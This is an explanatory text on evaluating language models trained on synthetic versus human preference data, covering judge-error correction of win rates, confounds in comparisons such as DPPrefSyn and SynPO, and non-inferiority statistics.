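A team does not need people to judge every answer. It can have them judge a sample, use the sample to measure the judge's errors, and correct the win rate for the whole test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapt a formula from 1978 that epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. (They are not the team that compared human labels with PaLM 2's.)

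Two error rates matter. Sensitivity, $q_1$, is the chance that the judge reports a win when people prefer the evaluated model's answer. Specificity, $q_0$, is the chance that it reports a loss when people prefer the opponent's. If the true win rate is $\theta$, the judge will on average report

$$p = q_1\theta + (1-q_0)(1-\theta)$$

The first term is the true wins that the judge recognises, and the second is the losses that it mistakes for wins. Solving for $\theta$ gives the corrected win rate, with hats for estimates from data:

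$$\hat\theta = \frac{\hat p - (1-\hat q_0)}{\hat q_1 - (1-\hat q_0)}$$

This works only if $q_0 + q_1$ is greater than 1, meaning that the judge does better than chance.

Now suppose two models face the same opponent and each truly wins 40% of the time. The judge likes the synthetic-data model's style. It therefore recognises more of that model's wins, but also mistakes more of its losses for wins:

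| | Real-data model | Synthetic-data model |
|---|---|---|
| True win rate | 40% | 40% |
| Sensitivity | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Specificity | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| True wins reported as wins | 0.80 × 40% = 32% | 0.90 × 40% = 36% |
| Losses reported as wins | 0.20 × 60% = 12% | 0.30 × 60% = 18% |
| Win rate reported by the judge | 44% | 54% |

The judge reports a 10-point lead between equal models. Correcting each win rate with that model's own error rates removes it:

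$$\frac{0.44-0.20}{0.80-0.20} = \frac{0.24}{0.60} = 0.40 \qquad\qquad \frac{0.54-0.30}{0.90-0.30} = \frac{0.24}{0.60} = 0.40$$

Pooling the human verdicts on both models would give a shared sensitivity of 0.85 and a shared specificity of 0.75. The corrected win rates would then be (0.44 − 0.25)/0.60 = 31.7% for the real-data model and (0.54 − 0.25)/0.60 = 48.3% for the synthetic-data model. The false lead would grow from 10 points to almost 17, because a shared correction divides the gap between the two models by $q_0+q_1-1$, which is less than 1 for any imperfect judge.

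Lee and colleagues' method assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates in the human-labelled sample as in the test, and they warn that differences in length or style can break this assumption. Preference leakage can break it too. The method therefore requires people to judge a sample of answers from each copy of the model, because old human verdicts on other models are not enough.

### What the correction costs

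The human-labelled sample has its own sampling error, and the correction magnifies it. Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance as

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta) \approx \frac{1}{(q_0+q_1-1)^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{(1-\theta)^2\,q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + \frac{\theta^2\,q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}\right]$$

where $n$ is the number of answers the model judges, and $m_0$ and $m_1$ are the numbers of human-labelled losses and wins. More model verdicts shrink only the first term. The other two depend on how many labels the team buys from people.

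In one example, Lee and colleagues report that about 200 human labels are enough for a 95% interval less than 10 points wide. The judge in that example has a specificity of 0.70 and gives a win rate of 30%, so the corrected win rate is zero and the lower half of the interval is cut off at zero. Near a true win rate of 40%, the same precision takes far more labels. For the real-data model above, 200 labels on randomly chosen prompts give a margin of about ±9 points, even with unlimited judge verdicts. A margin of ±5 points would take about 680 labels.

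Those 200 labels would give a margin of error of only 7 points if the team ignored the model judge and just counted the human verdicts. For a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity, both must exceed about 0.85 for the correction to improve on that human count. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges, including Claude Opus 4.6, on Arena votes, and none was accurate enough. GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, which is easier to judge.

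Another correction from the same comparison of methods often needs fewer labels. It adds the average difference between the human and judge verdicts on the labelled sample to the judge's win rate on the full test. In the example, this difference would be about −4 points for the real-data model and −14 for the synthetic-data model, so the corrected win rate is again 40% for both. Lee and colleagues show that this method goes wrong if the true win rate in the sample differs from that in the test. A team can avoid this by drawing the labelled prompts at random from the test.

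What matters most here is the gap between the two copies. With the example's error rates, unlimited model verdicts and independent samples, a 95% margin of 5 points on that gap requires roughly these numbers of labels:

| Method | Human labels for each model | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Correction by sensitivity and specificity | 1,370 | 2,740 |
| Human verdicts alone | 740 | 1,480 |
| Adding the average difference | 610 | 1,220 |

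At Lambert's prices of $1 to more than $10 per label, the cheapest of these options costs from about $1,200 to more than $12,000.

Correcting for a judge's errors can make a ranking less accurate if the correction relies on too few human labels. Lee and colleagues ranked six models by their Arena win rates, using 10% of the human votes to measure the judge's errors. With Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, the raw win rates never gave the correct order in 100 trials, while the corrected ones gave it in 37. With GPT-4.1, a better judge, the raw win rates gave the correct order in 86 trials and the corrected ones in only 46. With 40% of the votes, the correction helped GPT-4.1 as well, giving the correct order in 75 trials compared with 61 without it.

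## What a fair comparison holds fixed

Even a perfect judge's ratings could only show which of two models writes better answers. To attribute the difference to the source of the preferences, a researcher has to rule out every other difference between the two training runs. Published comparisons often don't control for all of these differences, and some of them affect the result more than the labels do.

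### Three questions that need different experiments

One question about synthetic preference data is whether a model's labels are as good as people's. To test this, a researcher keeps the same pairs, replaces the human labels with a model's, and trains one copy of the same starting model on each set of labels, as Lee and colleagues did with PaLM 2. If the two copies performed equally well, the labeling model could replace people for labeling pairs of that kind.

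A team with a fixed budget wants to know which kind of data will train the better model. At the prices in Lambert's textbook, $10,000 buys between about 1,000 and 10,000 human labels, or more than a million labels from a model. For this team, comparing equal numbers of pairs would ignore the main advantage of synthetic data. The budget also has to cover prompts and responses. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, point out that a model has to read both responses before choosing one, so labelling a pair can take more computation than writing a new answer.

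A developer who wants the best model can reasonably compare the best available synthetic and human datasets and use the one that performs better. But its lead may come from its prompts, its responses or its size. The same may be true of Skywork-Reward-V2's lead over HelpSteer3-Preference.

| | Same pairs, new labels | Same budget | Best available datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model and SFT | Same | Same | Same |
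| Prompts and responses | Same | May differ | May differ |
| Number of pairs | Same | As many as the money buys | As many as exist |
| Algorithm and tuning effort | Same | Same | Same |
| A lead is evidence of | Better labels | Better value | A better dataset overall |

Confusion arises when a researcher runs the experiment in the last column and reports the result as if it came from the first.

### What has to match

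The starting model can easily matter more than the preference data. Sharma and colleagues trained Llama 7B and Mistral 7B with DPO, once on pairs built with the model's own responses and once on pairs built with the other model's. These are the win rates on the original AlpacaEval:

| Model trained | Pairs with Llama's responses | Pairs with Mistral's responses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 45.0% | 47.6% |
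| Mistral 7B | 68.5% | 71.1% |

Swapping the pairs changed either model's win rate by 2.6 points, while swapping the model changed it by 23.5.

Both copies also need the same SFT data, and preferably the same SFT checkpoint. Fine-tuning each copy on the chosen responses from its own dataset makes the copies differ before preference training begins.

A comparison of human and synthetic labels must use the same prompts and responses for both. Labellers can only choose between the responses they are given, so careful labels on two poor responses may improve a model less than careless labels on two good ones. The effect of the data also depends on how likely the model in training is to write such responses itself. Song notes that fixed responses from a stronger model cause a mismatch, because training then concentrates on text the weaker model would rarely produce. If one dataset's responses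 come from the model in training and the other's come from elsewhere, the mismatch affects only the model trained on the second dataset.

Human and synthetic labels can also differ in whether the labeller rates or ranks responses. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) compared rating each response separately with ranking two responses against each other. The ratings disagreed with the rankings on 60% of comparisons, for both people and models. If people rank the pairs and a model rates the responses one at a time, the comparison mixes the effect of the labeller with the effect of the feedback format.

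Researchers should compare dataset sizes by counting preference pairs after filtering. Many synthetic pipelines discard pairs whose responses score too close together, so they end up with fewer pairs than prompts. If one dataset is still larger, training on a random subset of it that matches the smaller dataset's size can show whether size explains the result.

The training algorithm has a smaller effect than the preference data. Ivison and colleagues found that PPO beat DPO by up to 2.5% in maths and 1.2% in general domains, while better preference data improved instruction following and truthfulness by up to 8%. But if one copy of the model were trained with PPO and the other with DPO, the algorithm could still hide a modest difference between the datasets or create a false one.

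Equal tuning effort means trying the same number of settings for each copy and choosing between them on prompts outside the final test. The chosen settings can differ, since a learning rate that suits one dataset may be poor for another. Suppose a researcher tries six equally good settings for the synthetic-data copy and only one for the baseline, and each score varies by chance with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. The best of the six scores will be about 1 point too high on average.

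### How weak SFT answers flatter AI feedback

Many popular SFT datasets from 2023 contain answers by GPT-3.5, while the preference labels used after SFT often came from the stronger GPT-4. Models improved a good deal when trained on these labels. Sharma and colleagues suspected that this improvement, which looked like strong evidence for AI feedback, came mostly from compensating for mediocre SFT answers.

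The experiment used about 46,000 single-turn prompts from ShareGPT, a public collection of chatbot conversations. One group of models received SFT on GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the prompts. For each of the other prompts, GPT-4 chose between an answer from GPT-3.5 and one from the SFT model, and the SFT model was then trained on these choices with DPO. Other models received only SFT, on either GPT-3.5's or GPT-4's answers to all the prompts.

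When models were first fine-tuned on GPT-3.5's answers, preference training with GPT-4's feedback raised most models' win rates by more than 10 points. But models fine-tuned on GPT-4's answers, with no preference training, did as well or better. When GPT-4 both wrote the SFT answers and labelled the pairs, preference training added little or nothing. The results were similar when an early version of Claude did both.

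Sharma and colleagues illustrate one possible reason with a toy problem with 100 possible responses. A strong teacher mostly gives responses near the 80th percentile for quality, and a weak student near the 40th. Imitating the teacher takes the student close to the 80th percentile. If the student instead learns from perfect labels on pairs of its own responses, it improves but stays well below the teacher, because its pairs contain hardly any excellent responses to reinforce.

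GPT-4 labelled the training pairs and judged the results with the same prompt, which should have favoured the models trained on its labels. SFT still matched them, which makes the result more convincing. But preference leakage is stronger after SFT than after DPO, so GPT-4 may have overrated the models fine-tuned on its outputs. The tuning was also uneven, because Sharma and colleagues tried three learning rates for SFT but only one for DPO.

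They also warn against extending the result to human feedback. People find it easier to judge answers than to write them, so their comparisons can teach a model things that their written examples do not. A strong language model doesn't have this difficulty with writing.

The experiment suggests an inexpensive control for comparing human and synthetic preferences, which is to train a third copy of the model using only SFT on the chosen responses from the synthetic pairs. If this copy scores as high as the one trained on the full pairs, the synthetic dataset's benefit came from the quality of the chosen responses, and the preference labels added little.

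### A gain with no human baseline

A method can produce a large and genuine gain without providing any evidence about human data. Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Boosting Large Language Models with Synthetic Preference Data*, describe such a method, called SynPO. (They are not the team that tested GPT-5 on rewritten IFEval prompts.)

SynPO starts with 18,000 prompts from UltraFeedback and GPT-4 Turbo's answers to them. The model learns to write new prompts from three keywords, and writes 50,000 in each round. A copy of the model learns to turn the current model's answers into something closer to GPT-4 Turbo's. For each new prompt, the improved answer becomes the chosen response, and an answer from the original model becomes the rejected one. A small scoring model removes pairs in which the improvement is slight. Training on the remaining pairs produces the model for the next round.

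After four rounds of SynPO, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 had risen from 6.6% to 34.0% for Mistral 7B and from 5.4% to 32.1% for Llama 3 8B. Dong and colleagues also trained both models on a dataset that they label "Manual Collection". This dataset is UltraFeedback, and they state that GPT-4, not people, chose the preferences in it. Because no model in the experiment was trained on pairs in which people chose the better response, the results don't show how SynPO compares with human data.

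One of their own controls shows where much of the gain came from:

| Llama 3 8B | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 5.4% |
| SFT on the 18,000 GPT-4 Turbo answers | 20.1% |
| Preference training on UltraFeedback | 22.0% |
| SynPO, four rounds | 32.1% |

Imitating the GPT-4 Turbo answers produced 14.7 points of the 26.7-point gain, before any preference training. GPT-4 Turbo is also AlpacaEval 2's judge, and a bias toward its own style may have raised both the score after imitation and the final score. The lead over UltraFeedback may also reflect the number of prompts rather than better preferences, since SynPO generated up to 200,000 and UltraFeedback has about 61,000.

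Another of their experiments does hold the prompts fixed. They took 20,000 prompts from each of three sources and built the pairs for each set in two ways. SynPO's improved answers gave win rates of 21.7% to 24.3%. Sampling several answers from the model and ranking them with a scoring model gave 7.8% to 9.2%. The source of the prompts changed the result by less than 3 points, and the way of making the responses changed it by 12 to 16. (In the main experiment SynPO scored only 10.6% after its first round, so the two setups must have differed in some other way.)

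### How DPPrefSyn builds private pairs

Gao and Yang's 2026 study is more useful here because it includes a baseline trained on real data. Their method, DPPrefSyn, learns from a private set of human choices, then labels new responses to public prompts.

An embedding model $\psi$ first turns each prompt and response into a list of 1,024 numbers that represent its meaning and style. For every human pair, Gao and Yang subtract the rejected response's numbers from the chosen one's:

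$$d_i = \psi(x_i, y_w) - \psi(x_i, y_l)$$

People with similar tastes should produce differences that point in similar directions. Private principal component analysis compresses each difference to 20 numbers, and private clustering sorts the results into five groups. Each group gets its own reward model, a weighted sum of the 20 numbers, fitted with the Bradley–Terry loss.

For the test on OpenAssistant, the public prompts came from Alpaca, a set of 52,000 instructions written by an OpenAI model. A 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model generated five responses to each prompt, and one of the reward models picked the best and the worst. One prompt is a request to check the sentence "He finnished his meal and left the resturant". The chosen response corrects the sentence and lists the two misspelled words, while the rejected one only counts the mistakes.

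The privacy guarantee covers the human prompts, responses and choices. With a total privacy budget of $\varepsilon = 4$, the compression and the clustering each use 0.5, which leaves 3 for the reward models. The groups do not overlap, so changing one human pair affects only one group's reward model, and fitting all five models uses no more of the budget than fitting the one with the largest privacy loss. Writing and scoring new responses uses none of the budget.

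A formal guarantee of $\varepsilon = 4$ is fairly loose. Since $e^4 \approx 55$, changing one record could make some outcomes up to 55 times as likely. Gao and Yang therefore ran an attack to detect whether a given pair was in the private data. On their scale, where 50 is no better than guessing, the attack scored about 51 against models trained on the synthetic pairs, and 62 to 70 against models trained on the real pairs with the same formal guarantee.

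### The headline result and what differs behind it

The baseline trains the chat model directly on the real pairs. In its private version, the training algorithm limits how much any one example can change the model and adds random noise to each update. These are the win rates of Pythia-2.8B against OpenAssistant's preferred answers, after SFT and DPO:

| Training data | $\varepsilon = 4$ | No privacy noise |
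|---|---|---|
| Real pairs | 6.12% | 8.20% |
| DPPrefSyn pairs | 11.85% | 12.36% |

The copy trained on synthetic data with privacy protection won on 11.85% of the 712 test prompts (about 84), compared with 8.20% (about 58) for the copy trained on real data without protection. When GPT-4o directly compared answers from the noise-free copies trained on synthetic and real data, it preferred the synthetic-data copy's answers 74% of the time, so the lead isn't due to chance on a few prompts.

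The two copies share a starting model, a test and a judge. They differ in almost everything else:

| | DPPrefSyn | Real data |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 52,000 from Alpaca | 14,167 examples from OpenAssistant |
| Responses | A Llama chat model | Mostly volunteers |
| Labels | Reward models fitted to human choices | Volunteers |
| Examples for SFT | Up to 52,000 | About 7,083 |
| Pairs for DPO | Up to 52,000 | About 7,083 |
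| Learning rate for SFT | $5\times10^{-7}$ | $5\times10^{-5}$ |
| Learning rate for DPO | $1\times10^{-6}$ | $1\times10^{-5}$ |
| Passes through the data, SFT and DPO | 1 and 3 | 2 and 3 |
| Batch size | 64 | 16 |

Gao and Yang used half the real data for SFT and half for DPO, because the privacy accounting is simpler if each person's data is used in only one stage. They list the noise-free baseline as the same method without a privacy limit, so it probably had the same split, although it didn't need one for privacy. If DPPrefSyn discarded few pairs, each stage had about a seventh as many examples with real data as with synthetic data.

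The tuning did not obviously favour DPPrefSyn. Gao and Yang searched six learning rates for the baseline, and for the synthetic-data copy they followed the settings of Rafailov and colleagues. But they report only one learning rate per stage for each baseline model, regardless of the amount of noise. A rate that works well with noise may be a poor choice without it.

### What happened between SFT and DPO

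Gao and Yang report scores after each stage, which makes it possible to see where the lead arose. These are the noise-free results for Pythia-2.8B on their three tests:

| Test | Training data | After SFT | After DPO | Added by DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant | Real | 4.75% | 8.20% | 3.45 |
| OpenAssistant | Synthetic | 9.80% | 12.36% | 2.56 |
| HH | Real | 31.98% | 38.72% | 6.74 |
| HH | Synthetic | 55.95% | 57.53% | 1.58 |
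| TL;DR | Real | 23.82% | 64.52% | 40.70 |
| TL;DR | Synthetic | 62.55% | 72.20% | 9.65 |

On TL;DR, the synthetic-data copy led by almost 39 points after SFT and by less than 8 after DPO, which trained each copy on comparisons. At $\varepsilon = 4$, the lead similarly shrank from about 40 points to under 6. The lead after SFT came from imitation, since one copy had learned to write like a Llama chat model and the other like the summaries in the human dataset. The judging prompt may have contributed, because it did not ask for brevity and Gao and Yang let the Llama model use up to 50 words.

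DPO on the preference pairs also narrowed the synthetic data's lead on the other two tests. In every case, that lead was already there after SFT.

Gao and Yang suggest that DPO adds less to the synthetic-data copy because SFT has already made it good, leaving less room for improvement. The gain from human pairs is still at least twice as large on every test when each gain is converted to the model term in AlpacaEval's regression, which allows for the different starting points. The win-rate scale alone therefore does not explain the difference. The larger gain hints that the human pairs carried more useful information about preferences, but the evidence is weak because the real-data copy's DPO learning rate was ten times higher.

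On HH, a linear reward model of the kind DPPrefSyn uses picked the same response as people on 66% of test pairs, which is independent reason to doubt that the synthetic labels were especially good. Yet a copy of the language model trained on such labels beat the copy trained on human data by nearly 19 points on the same dataset. Better responses explain that gap far more easily than the labels do.

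### Changing only the generator

Gao and Yang repeated the OpenAssistant experiment with three newer models and two generators. The reward models still learned from the same human choices, so what changed between the two synthetic columns was who wrote the responses. These are the noise-free win rates after DPO:

| Model trained | Before training | Real data | Synthetic, Qwen-3-4B-Instruct | Synthetic, Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
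|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-4B | 48.17% | 59.41% | 87.08% | 52.11% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 7.30% | 33.85% | 37.08% | 36.66% |
| Llama-3-8B | 16.15% | 59.13% | 61.52% | 44.10% |

For Llama-3-8B, synthetic data was slightly better than real data with one generator and 15 points worse with the other. Someone who tested only one generator would conclude either that synthetic preferences match human ones or that they fail badly, when the difference came from the generator and not from the preferences.

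Synthetic data had its largest lead over real data, almost 28 points, when Qwen-3-4B was trained on responses from Qwen-3-4B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model from the same family. The style of such a closely related model may be particularly easy to copy. But the choice of generator hardly mattered for Gemma.

Sharma and colleagues found a much smaller effect, 2.6 points, when they swapped the source of the responses. They kept the SFT answers the same, and GPT-3.5 still wrote one response in each pair. Gao and Yang's generator wrote all the SFT examples and both responses in every pair, so it had far more influence on the final model.

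### What the ablations settle

Gao and Yang ran two further experiments with Pythia-2.8B at $\varepsilon = 4$ to test whether DPPrefSyn wins because of better prompts or a stronger generator, one for each explanation. In the second, the Llama chat model wrote new responses for the baseline, a reward model ranked them, and the chat model then trained privately on the resulting pairs. That experiment presumably used OpenAssistant's prompts.

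| Method | Prompts | Responses | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | OpenAssistant | Original | 6.12% |
| Baseline with new responses | OpenAssistant | Llama chat model | 9.52% |
| DPPrefSyn | OpenAssistant | Llama chat model | 10.39% |
| DPPrefSyn | Alpaca | Llama chat model | 11.85% |

DPPrefSyn kept most of its lead when it used OpenAssistant's prompts, so the prompts are not the main explanation for the lead. Its score fell from 11.85% with 52,000 Alpaca prompts to 10.39% with OpenAssistant's, but that may be because there were fewer prompts. DPPrefSyn scored 9.55% with 10,000 Alpaca prompts, so 10.39% is about what one would expect from some 14,000 prompts of either kind.

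DPPrefSyn also keeps its lead with less data than the noise-free baseline. It reached 9.44% with only 5,000 Alpaca prompts, while the baseline reached 8.20% with 14,167 real examples. Using all 52,000 prompts widened the lead from 1.24 points to 3.65.

Giving the baseline new responses had a larger effect, closing 3.40 points of the 5.73-point gap, or 59%. Gao and Yang conclude that the gains do not come simply from a stronger generator, because DPPrefSyn at 11.85% still beat the improved baseline at 9.52%. But those two copies had different prompts, and probably different numbers of them. The two middle rows are a better comparison, because both methods use the Llama chat model and apparently the same prompts. They differ by 0.87 points, about six of the 712 test prompts, which is well within sampling error.

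Even that comparison cannot show whether human labels are as good as synthetic ones. When Gao and Yang matched the responses, they removed the human labels from the improved baseline, because a reward model ranked the new responses. The comparison is therefore between two private methods, one that adds noise while building the dataset and one that adds noise while training the chat model. This is useful for a hospital or company that has to protect its data.

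Privacy noise also complicates the result. Removing it raised the original baseline by 2.08 points, from 6.12% to 8.20%. If removing it raised the improved baseline by the same amount, that baseline would reach 11.6%, less than a point below DPPrefSyn's noise-free score of 12.36%. Gao and Yang do not report the actual figure because they ran both ablations only at $\varepsilon = 4$. They also changed prompts and responses in separate experiments, neither of which removed the differences in data splitting, learning rate and batch size.

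### A test that would isolate the labels

The obvious remedy is to have people choose between the Llama chat model's responses to OpenAssistant prompts. At Lambert's prices, 14,167 such labels would cost from about $14,000 to more than $140,000.

A cheaper experiment, with no new human labels, would fit DPPrefSyn's reward models to half of an existing human dataset and use them to relabel the pairs in the other half. Two copies of a model would start from the same SFT checkpoint, trained on a third dataset. One would then learn from the relabelled pairs and the other from the same pairs with their original human labels. The researcher would try the same number of training settings for each copy and add no privacy noise. The only difference between the two copies would be their labels, and about a third of these would differ if the reward models matched the human labels as often as the one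 on HH did.

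## How to decide whether a difference is small enough

Suppose a team trains one copy of a model on synthetic preference data and another on human preference data. Both copies answer AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, and the same judge compares their answers with those of the same baseline model. The synthetic-data model wins on 41% of prompts and the human-data model on 43%. A gap this small does not by itself show that the synthetic data is good enough.

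### Why "not significant" does not mean "equally good"

A significance test calculates how often chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one if the two models were equally good. Researchers usually call the gap "not significant" if this would happen more than 5% of the time. Here the figure is about 42%.

A small test can miss a large difference. With only 50 prompts, even a 15-point gap would not be statistically significant. If "not significant" were taken to mean "equal", a team could claim equality just by testing on too few prompts.

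For years, medical researchers mistook the lack of a significant difference for evidence that two treatments were equivalent. *Evaluating rural health outcomes* cites a review of 88 reports from 1992 to 1996 that investigated or claimed equivalence. In 59 of them (67%), the researchers claimed equivalence on that basis. Only 23% of the reports used a suitable test with limits set in advance.

A confidence interval is more informative, because it gives the range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well. If researchers repeated an experiment many times with new prompts, about 95% of their 95% intervals would contain the true difference. The calculation uses the standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate. For two independent win rates $p_s$ (synthetic) and $p_r$ (real) on $n$ prompts each,

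$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p_s(1-p_s)}{n}+\frac{p_r(1-p_r)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.2419+0.2451}{805}} \approx 0.0246$$

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the observed gap. For a gap of −2 points, it runs from about −6.8 to +2.8, so the synthetic-data model could be almost 7 points worse than the baseline or almost 3 points better.

### Non-inferiority and equivalence

To decide whether that range is acceptable, the team needs a non-inferiority margin, the largest shortfall it would still count as matching the baseline. Suppose it sets the margin at 3 points before the test. The synthetic-data model is non-inferior if the whole interval lies above −3, and the two models are equivalent if the whole interval also lies below +3.

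Both tests reverse the usual burden of proof. A non-inferiority test assumes that the synthetic-data model is worse by at least the margin until the data rule this out. An equivalence test must also rule out that the synthetic-data model is better by 3 points or more. A team that wants to save money on labels usually needs only non-inferiority, since a better result from synthetic data would also be acceptable.

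*A clinician's guide to the assessment and interpretation of noninferiority trials* shows how to read an interval against a margin. Applied to a 3-point margin, the approach gives these readings:

| 95% interval for synthetic minus real | Reading |
|---|---|
| −2 to +1 | Non-inferior and equivalent |
| −1 to +5 | Non-inferior, but possibly better by more than the margin |
| −6.8 to +2.8 | Inconclusive |
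| −2.5 to −0.5 | Worse, but still non-inferior |
| −7 to −1 | Worse, perhaps by more than the margin |
| −9 to −4 | Worse by more than the margin |

The example falls in the third row. The team has not shown that the synthetic data is good enough, nor that it is worse.

A large test can show both that a shortfall is real and that it is small, so the fourth row is not contradictory. In *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles in English and Korean, four models scored differently on the two languages by a statistically detectable amount, but the gaps were at most 4.8 points, within the equivalence margin of 10.

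Sources differ on which confidence interval to use. *Through the looking glass* notes that equivalence trials typically use a 90% interval, which matches a one-sided test at the 5% level. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends 95%, which is stricter. The choice doesn't change the result here, because even the narrower 90% interval runs from −6.0 to +2.0.

### Where the margin comes from

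Almost any two models count as equivalent if the margin is wide enough, so the team has to justify the margin it chooses. Medical trials often base the margin on how much the standard treatment helps compared with a placebo. In preference training, the SFT model can serve as the placebo.

According to *Equivalence and noninferiority trials*, the margin should at least be smaller than the lower 95% confidence limit of the standard treatment's benefit, because otherwise a new treatment with no benefit could pass. *Study Design Considerations for the Evaluation of Pancreatic Enzyme Replacement Therapy* describes a stricter rule from US drug regulators, under which the new treatment typically has to preserve at least half of that lower limit.

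Suppose an earlier test put the SFT model at 30% and the real-data model at 43%, with a 95% interval of 9.7 to 16.3 points for the gain. Half the lower bound gives a margin of just under 5 points. *NOLLI*'s 10-point margin would be far too wide here, because a model could pass after losing most of the benefit of preference training.

The right margin also depends on what the cheaper option saves. *Interpreting the results of noninferiority trials* notes that a treatment 90% or even 50% as effective as the standard one can be worthwhile if it is safer or cheaper. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), which compares machine-learning methods using a 2-point margin, recommends a smaller margin where mistakes have serious consequences. It counts a method as more efficient if it is non-inferior and clearly uses less of at least one resource. Developers of synthetic data usually want to claim this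 kind of efficiency.

A team that picks the margin after seeing the results can always pick one that its model passes. *PRISM* (2026), a study of tool-calling models unrelated to the feedback dataset of the same name, labels its margin analysis exploratory because a reviewer suggested the 7-point margin after the main results were known. All five comparisons met that margin. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) avoids the choice by reporting the tightest margin that the data support. For the example, that is about 6 points, and readers can decide whether a possible 6-point loss is acceptable.

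### Comparing the models prompt by prompt

The interval above treats the two win rates as if they came from separate sets of prompts. In fact both models answered the same 805. If some prompts are easy to win and others hard, the two models will tend to win and lose on the same ones, and a paired analysis can take advantage of this. These counts fit the example:

| | Real-data model wins | Real-data model loses |
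|---|---|---|
| Synthetic-data model wins | 240 | 90 |
| Synthetic-data model loses | 106 | 369 |

The two models had the same result on 609 of the 805 prompts, so the whole gap comes from the other 196. The real-data model won 16 more of those than the synthetic-data model did, a difference of 2 percentage points over all 805 prompts.

In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) gives the standard error for paired results as

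$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_s^2+\mathrm{SE}_r^2-2\rho\,\mathrm{SE}_s\,\mathrm{SE}_r}$$

where $\mathrm{SE}_s$ and $\mathrm{SE}_r$ are the standard errors of the two win rates and $\rho$ is the correlation between the models' results on the same prompt. The counts in the table give a correlation of 0.5. The standard error falls from 2.46 to 1.74 points, and the 95% interval narrows to about −5.4 to +1.4. With a 3-point margin the result is still inconclusive, but the improvement cost nothing.

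A correlation of 0.5 is realistic for some tests. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of models and found that the standard error of the difference between their scores was usually about the same as the standard error of one model's score. For two models with similar scores, this implies a correlation of about 0.5. Wang only used tests with right and wrong answers, so a team that uses win rates should calculate the correlation from its own results.

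The standard error also needs adjusting when prompts are related. On MT-Bench, for example, a model that misunderstands a question may also fail its follow-up. Miller recommends treating each group of related prompts as a unit in the calculation. On one reading test, this made the standard error three times as large.

### How many prompts are enough

Power is the chance that a test will establish non-inferiority when the models are equally good. With 805 prompts, a 3-point margin and a one-sided 5% level, power is about 34% for the unpaired analysis and 53% for the paired one. Even with the paired analysis, a team whose synthetic data works as well as human data would fail to establish non-inferiority about half the time.

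For equally good models, the number of prompts needed for 80% power is

$$n = \frac{(1.645+0.842)^2\,V}{M^2}$$

Here $M$ is the margin and $V$ is the variance of the difference between the two results on a single prompt. The value 1.645 comes from the one-sided 5% level, and 0.842 from the 80% power. With win rates near 42%, $V$ is about 0.487 for unpaired results and half that for paired results with a correlation of 0.5:

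| | Unpaired | Paired |
|---|---|---|
| Equal models, 3-point margin | About 3,300 prompts | About 1,700 |
| Equal models, 2-point margin | About 7,500 | About 3,800 |
| Synthetic data truly 1 point worse, 3-point margin | About 7,500 | About 3,800 |

The last two rows match because the true difference is 2 points from the margin in both. AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard and WildBench each have too few prompts for even the smallest of these tests.

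Having each model answer every prompt several times can also reduce noise, because some of it comes from the random choice of words in each answer. In an example from Miller with invented scores, two answers per question cut the variance of the average score by a third, and four cut it by half. Wang estimated that on HumanEval, a coding test with 164 questions, pairing lowered the smallest detectable difference between typical models from 11 points to 8. Pairing combined with averaging many answers lowered it to between 2 and 4. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, since this changes the model's behaviour and can make scores vary more across questions.

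### The share of the gain recovered

A 2-point shortfall means more if preference training gained 3 points than if it gained 13. The share of the gain recovered expresses this:

$$\text{share} = \frac{\text{synthetic}-\text{SFT}}{\text{real}-\text{SFT}} = \frac{41-30}{43-30} = \frac{11}{13} \approx 85\%$$

The 85% figure is uncertain because all three scores have errors, and an error in the SFT score affects both the numerator and the denominator. If the three models' results correlate with one another at 0.5, a standard method for ratios gives a 95% interval of about 62% to 113%. The synthetic data may therefore have recovered anywhere from less than two thirds of the gain to slightly more than all of it.

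Suppose the SFT model scored 40% instead. The shortfall is still 2 points, but the real-data model's gain is now 3 points, so the share falls to 33%. One more point for the synthetic-data model would double the share to 67%. The real-data model's gain has a margin of error of 3.4 points, so that model may not be better than the SFT model. The share therefore has no finite 95% interval, and the team should report the three scores without the share.

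The share also depends on the opponent, as Tsai and colleagues' results with a cheaper labeller showed.

### Differences between training runs

All the intervals so far apply to two particular trained models. Comparing the datasets themselves also requires accounting for variation between training runs, because training again on the same data would produce a slightly different model. The training seed is a number that determines random choices such as the order of the examples, and changing it can change the score.

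In *CaveBench* (2026), a test of physical reasoning, two runs of the preference-training method KTO that differed only in their seed scored 35.0% and 41.5% on the same 200 questions. The gap was smaller over the whole test, where they scored 47.8% and 50.3%. Two runs of SimPO, another preference-training method, both scored 57.2% on the whole test. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that variation between training runs was about twice as large as the usual error from the choice of test questions.

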